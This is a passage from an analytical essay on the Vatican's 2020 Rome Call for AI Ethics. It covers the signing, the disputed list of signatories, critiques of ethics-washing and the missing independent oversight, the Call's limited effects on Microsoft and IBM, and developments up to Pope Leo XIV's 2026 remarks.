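The academy's general assembly began with a workshop called "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health", held in the Vatican on 26 and 27 February. According to Ofcs.report, the academy's 160 members and 300 other registered participants were to attend. Health was a large part of the programme. Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bioengineering, argued at the press conference with Paglia and Benanti that AI should support doctors without reducing their responsibility. The Call doesn't mention medicine, which is surprising for a text from a bioethics academy.

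The signing took place on 28 February at a public event in an auditorium on Via della Conciliazione, the avenue that leads to St Peter's Square. Benanti told Tews that the venue was technically in Italy and that they chose it partly because it made access to the pope easier. Rome Call's *Speeches* gives the event's title as "RenAIssance. For a Human-centric Artificial Intelligence". Its extracts from the speeches include identical words under the names of Benanti and David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, so the page does not reliably show what Benanti told the audience.

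Reports disagree about who signed. Rome Call's official press release, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), is dated the day of the ceremony and lists the academy, Microsoft, IBM, the FAO and the Italian government. Sassoli took part in the ceremony but is not on this list. Kahn included him as a signatory and left out Italy. The official list is almost certainly right, because FAO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence's transformative power to make food systems more efficient* (2020), published on the day of the ceremony, agrees with it.

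The FAO and the Italian government appear to have joined late, or at least the academy announced them late. The advertisement of 15 February named only Microsoft and IBM as signatories. It mentioned that Smith and Kelly would meet the FAO's Qu Dongyu about research on technology for agriculture and the environment. Ten days later, Benanti still named only the academy and the two companies.

However, the final text has a phrase about using AI to ensure "sustainable food systems in the future", which the FAO quoted in its press release. The phrase comes at the end of a long sentence about caring for the planet and looks like an addition. Somebody may have added it for the FAO, which would mean the organisation was involved before the ceremony, but it would also fit the academy's own interest in the environment. In a later speech reported by FAO (2026), Qu said that the organisation had signed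 in response to an invitation from Francis. Benanti said that the FAO and others "jumped in" once the text existed. Both accounts could be true, since the FAO may have been invited after most of the drafting was done.

There is even less information about how the Italian government became involved. None of the accounts of the signing explains who approached the ministry of Paola Pisano, who signed for Italy, or when the ministry agreed. Benanti had already worked on the government's AI strategy, so he is an obvious possible link.

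America Magazine (2020) reported before the event that the organisers planned an audio-video link with Francis. But the pope was unwell, and Paglia read his address for him in the Clementine Hall of the Apostolic Palace. The address included greetings to those following from the auditorium. Kahn wrote that the signatories presented the document to Francis that day. This was certainly the plan, but it is doubtful that they did so in person.

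Francis described the Call as "an important step" and expressed support for its signatories, but he did not sign it himself. Benanti told Tews in 2025 that the first signature was the Catholic Church's, but Paglia signed as president of the academy, which is a narrower commitment.

The address was also more critical of the technology industry than the Call. Francis warned that a select few know everything about everyone else, while everyone else knows nothing about them, and that knowledge and wealth were accumulating in a few hands. He argued that it was not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers who make algorithms, and he wanted new "intermediate social bodies" to represent the ethical views of users and educators. The Call that Microsoft and IBM had just signed did not provide for such bodies.

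## The academy's independence and the objections to the partnership

### What each side wanted

Paglia openly wanted influence over how companies build AI. In the La Repubblica advertisement of February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life quoted him hoping for an "ideal table" where governments, economists, philosophers and religious people would gather, with the charter as a guide. At the press conference ten days later, Benanti was more specific, saying he wanted ethical principles "to be present in the AI products" that Microsoft and IBM develop and sell. In 2021 Paglia added that no organisation could deal with these questions alone, so moral theologians had to find practical steps that involved the people making the technology.

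Smith's stated reason was that Microsoft needed ethical advice. On the day of the signing, he told McCormick that the principles were "a real framework for the future". IBM's Kelly openly gave public trust as a motive. In the Rome Call's press release, he predicted that society would trust AI more when people saw that it had an ethical foundation and that the companies behind it were dealing with questions of trust and responsibility.

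In 2024, Washington Post reporters wrote that Microsoft and some other companies appeared eager for the Church's "seal of approval" while the public worried about lost jobs and misinformation. They also thought that AI gave the Church a chance to reassert a moral authority weakened by its handling of clerical sexual abuse. Neither Smith nor Paglia has given these as reasons for the partnership. The inference about Microsoft is plausible, since Smith runs a large lobbying operation and told the Post that the company had to find ways to work with governments. The inference about the Church is harder to test. The academy had already chosen technology as the theme of its 2017 assembly, but it may have had more than one reason for its interest.

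### Whether the Church lent its authority too cheaply

The most common objection is that the Call was "ethics-washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for cases where ethics improves a company's reputation but doesn't bind it, and product plans and release dates still drive its decisions.

The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020), published three days after the signing, pointed out that the Call's values were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's, and that critics saw such programmes as a way to avoid government regulation. The first point is correct, and Microsoft gave up very little by signing because the six principles closely match its own. IBM took on more on paper because its own list was shorter.

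Jay Richards, a Catholic and a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, objected from the opposite political direction. In Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?* he accepted the Call's moral claims but found most of them obvious, and complained that the document added no fresh Catholic view. He also thought it odd that the Academy for Life had taken the lead instead of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. His main worry was that two giant companies had signed a text favouring new regulation. He feared "an ecclesiastical version of regulatory capture", since large companies can help write rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

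The Next Web feared too little regulation and Richards feared too much, but both expected the companies to shape it. The Call gives that concern only limited support. It encourages new forms of regulation but proposes no mechanism, which leaves companies room to fill in the details but also gives them nothing specific to lobby for. Neither critic identified a law that the Call had weakened or changed in the companies' favour, though both wrote too early to find one.

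Paglia had tried to answer such criticism in advance. At the press conference of 25 February 2020, he said that by signing, the academy "does not initiate exclusive industrial partnerships, nor does it sponsor anything". He said it was sharing part of the journey "without naivety" with those who were serious about the good of humanity and "willing even to pay the costs that may result" (Holy See Press Office's text of his speech).

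This denial is narrower than it seems. Paglia ruled out an *exclusive* partnership, so the academy could still work with Microsoft and IBM as long as others could join. Dobush reported that the academy had sponsored a thesis prize a year earlier, which it announced jointly with Microsoft. This doesn't contradict Paglia, who was talking about the signing, but it would be wrong to conclude from his statement that the academy had never sponsored anything with a company.

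He was aware of the risk. In his 2021 article he wrote that people had to interpret Catholic social teaching precisely enough to stop a profit-centred business ethics from exploiting its principles. The Call's six principles are hard to reconcile with that standard.

### General principles and no inspector

Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, argued on the day of the signing that technology companies needed binding, detailed policies. Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) quotes her as calling specificity "critical" to dealing with the harms AI systems could cause. Her institute wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and to protect whistleblowers, neither of which the Call requires.

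Stuart Madnick of the MIT Sloan School of Management made a related point to McCormick. Perhaps nobody will disagree with the basic idea of transparency, he said, but two people who endorse it may mean very different things by it.

Facial recognition shows how much the principles leave open. Suppose a company sells a system to a police force. It can explain in principle how the system matches faces, test it for equal accuracy across ethnic groups, secure the data and name a manager responsible for it. The company could claim to satisfy most or all of the six principles, whether the police use the system to find a missing child or to identify people at a peaceful protest. The principles deal mainly with how well a company builds the system, but the objection to identifying protesters is that nobody should use the system for that, however well it is built.

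The Call rules out chatbots that pretend to be people, because it requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine. But that requirement is in the ethics chapter, outside the signatories' joint commitment.

*Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a study of recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see online), makes a milder version of this criticism. It describes the Call as a fundamental initiative but finds that turning its principles into design methods is a significant challenge. Paglia had conceded in 2021 that applying the principles was not automatic and required continuous attention.

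The academy's spokesperson defended the Call to Axios as a "first step toward awareness and engagement". Patrick Roberts, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, gave a better defence in *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020). He acknowledged that the Church could not regulate anything outside the Vatican, but thought it could offer a language of human dignity that technology companies might listen to. He argued that people would find it unfair if an algorithm barred somebody from a flight without giving a reason, even if they accepted a similar decision by a security guard. Dignity gives a reason to keep human beings involved in important decisions, even though it isn't a right that a person can enforce in court.

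This is a good argument for the Church to speak about AI. It doesn't explain why the companies should sign the same text, or how anyone would know whether they kept to it. The Next Web called for independent outside oversight, and pointed out that Microsoft claimed to have given up significant sales on the advice of its AI ethics committee but offered no details of which technologies it had restricted.

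In a February 2025 interview that Periódico Avenida (2025) republished in Spanish, Paglia gave his clearest reason for involving the companies. He said that Europe had already made rules for AI without directly involving politics and the large technology companies, and that rules written without them had little meaning or value. His account of the European rules is doubtful, since elected politicians passed the EU's AI Act in 2024. His argument for involving companies is more reasonable, because they know how their systems work and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. But this is a reason to consult companies, which a regulator can do while still inspecting them.

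In the same interview, Paglia said that the Holy See promoted the Call but that it belonged to its signatories, because they took on the responsibility. In practice, this leaves each signatory to judge its own conduct.

Nobody central to the partnership seems to think this is enough. Horowitz reported that Benanti does not believe the industry can regulate itself. Smith told GeekWire in January 2023 that responsible AI needed both voluntary steps and law, and that it would be naive to expect everyone with access to AI to use it only for good.

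The Call's supporters and critics disagree about whether pledges make legislation more likely. Smith told GeekWire that progress by responsible companies would make it easier to pass laws. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argues instead that such declarations give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation. The EU's AI Act is some evidence against the strong form of this argument, because the EU legislated despite many pledges. It doesn't show that the pledges helped, and other governments may have reacted differently.

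### Money, hospitality and friendship

The academy's links with the companies could also have weakened its independence in less visible ways. Microsoft backed the thesis prize, and both companies received Paglia's delegation in September 2019. It is unclear who paid for the journey. These are small favours by corporate standards, and there is no evidence that they changed the Call's text. But the academy received them while it was preparing a document about the companies' conduct, when it most needed some distance from them.

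The personal relationships may have mattered more than the money. According to The Next Web, Paglia said the partnership grew out of his friendships with the leaders of the technology companies. In February 2022 Smith and his chief of staff, Carol Ann Browne, visited Paglia privately at the Vatican with their spouses, and Microsoft used the occasion to reaffirm its support, as Rome Call (2022) announced. Such friendships can get an archbishop a hearing that a stranger would not get, but they can also make him reluctant to criticise his friends in public.

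Paglia's main assurance was that Smith had offered the academy full freedom. The only evidence for this is Paglia's word, and a promise from one company would not settle whether the academy was independent. Smith did tell GeekWire that it was up to the Vatican when to admit other companies. The academy's refusal of Huawei also suggests that it controlled who could sign, but Huawei was a Chinese competitor of Microsoft, so refusing it is weak evidence of independence from Microsoft.

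Benanti told Horowitz that he receives no payment from Microsoft. This is useful to know, but it covers only one man and one company.

The churchmen's public statements are better evidence. On the day of the signing, Francis's address warned about the concentration of knowledge and wealth in a few hands. Benanti has argued that AI companies should be liable for training chatbots on copyrighted work, which is against the interests of Microsoft and most of its competitors. So the partnership did not stop them from criticizing the industry as a whole. Publicly criticizing Microsoft or IBM by name would be a stronger sign of independence, but neither Paglia nor Benanti does so in their interviews about the Call.

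### Effects on the companies

The best-known claim that the Call changed a product comes from Smith. He told The Washington Post in 2024 that Microsoft had developed technology that could copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech but "chose not to release" it. The Post presented this as proof that the Vatican's views had influenced business decisions.

Smith's words, as the Post quoted them, were more cautious. He said that the Rome principles were "definitely part of what has helped us" to take a broad-minded approach to AI, and that they had provided a humanistic and intellectual frame. He did not say that Microsoft would have released the tool without them. The company had other good reasons to hold it back, including the risk of fraud, lawsuits and bad publicity. It also had its own Responsible AI Standard, which it had adopted in 2022. When GeekWire asked Smith whether Microsoft's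 teams applied the Call's principles in their choices, he said yes, and then described engineers applying that standard. The Call may have contributed to the decision, but it was probably not the main cause.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, made a more modest and more believable claim. She told the Post that the Call's emphasis on inclusion had influenced Microsoft's decision to start a fellowship for researchers and civil society leaders, largely from poorer countries. The fellows helped the company develop tests of AI models in several languages. Crampton connects a particular principle to a particular decision, though she is describing her own employer.

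IBM's clearest contribution was in education. In October 2022 it organised a summit with the academy and the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* records that 36 universities sent representatives and eight of them signed the Call. Participants discussed a shared catalogue of courses and ways to add AI ethics to required curricula. The summit fits the Call's education chapter well but is not evidence that IBM changed its products or services.

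The Church gave the project a permanent organization, the RenAIssance Foundation. Francis established it on 12 April 2021, with its seat at the academy, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024). The foundation promotes the Call and recruits signatories, but it does not seem to inspect them.

Smith and IBM's Dario Gil returned to the Vatican on 10 January 2023, when Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Call. L'Osservatore Romano (2023) reported that Francis greeted Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, and told the meeting that it was "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm. The Italian text of his address, *Discorso del Santo Padre Francesco* (2023), gives the example of a person seeking asylum. This limit is much firmer than anything in the six principles, and a company could break it.

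More religious leaders signed the Call at Hiroshima in July 2024, where IBM renewed its commitment and Smith spoke again, according to another Holy See Press Office release (2024). The meetings made the Call much more widely representative without making it more demanding of the companies that had signed in 2020.

### The Call in 2026

Renzo Pegoraro had succeeded Paglia as president of both the academy and the foundation by October 2025, when the software company Salesforce signed the Rome Call. In the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Pegoraro welcomed the signature as "translating ethics into practice" and not just stating abstract principles. The announcement lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm among the technology companies that had signed. It does not mention Google, which Smith had said was absent in 2023, or OpenAI, Microsoft's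 partner.

The Call is still attracting support. The Roya Institute, which works on human rights and discrimination, joined in January 2026. According to the Rome Call's website, the foundation reached an agreement with the UN's University for Peace in March, and the academy reached one with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November. Benanti is now the foundation's scientific director.

Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, has instead emphasized institutions. On 30 October 2026 he addressed AI experts at a Vatican meeting that the academy held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo said that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, but that institutions able to put them into practice, especially international ones, were missing. He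 called this "perhaps" the most urgent challenge. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people could challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

Leo was speaking about AI in general, but his list is close to what Whittaker and The Next Web had found missing from the Call in 2020. The Call outlines shared standards, but independent oversight and remedies would need a body with the power to examine Microsoft and IBM, and the academy has never had that power.
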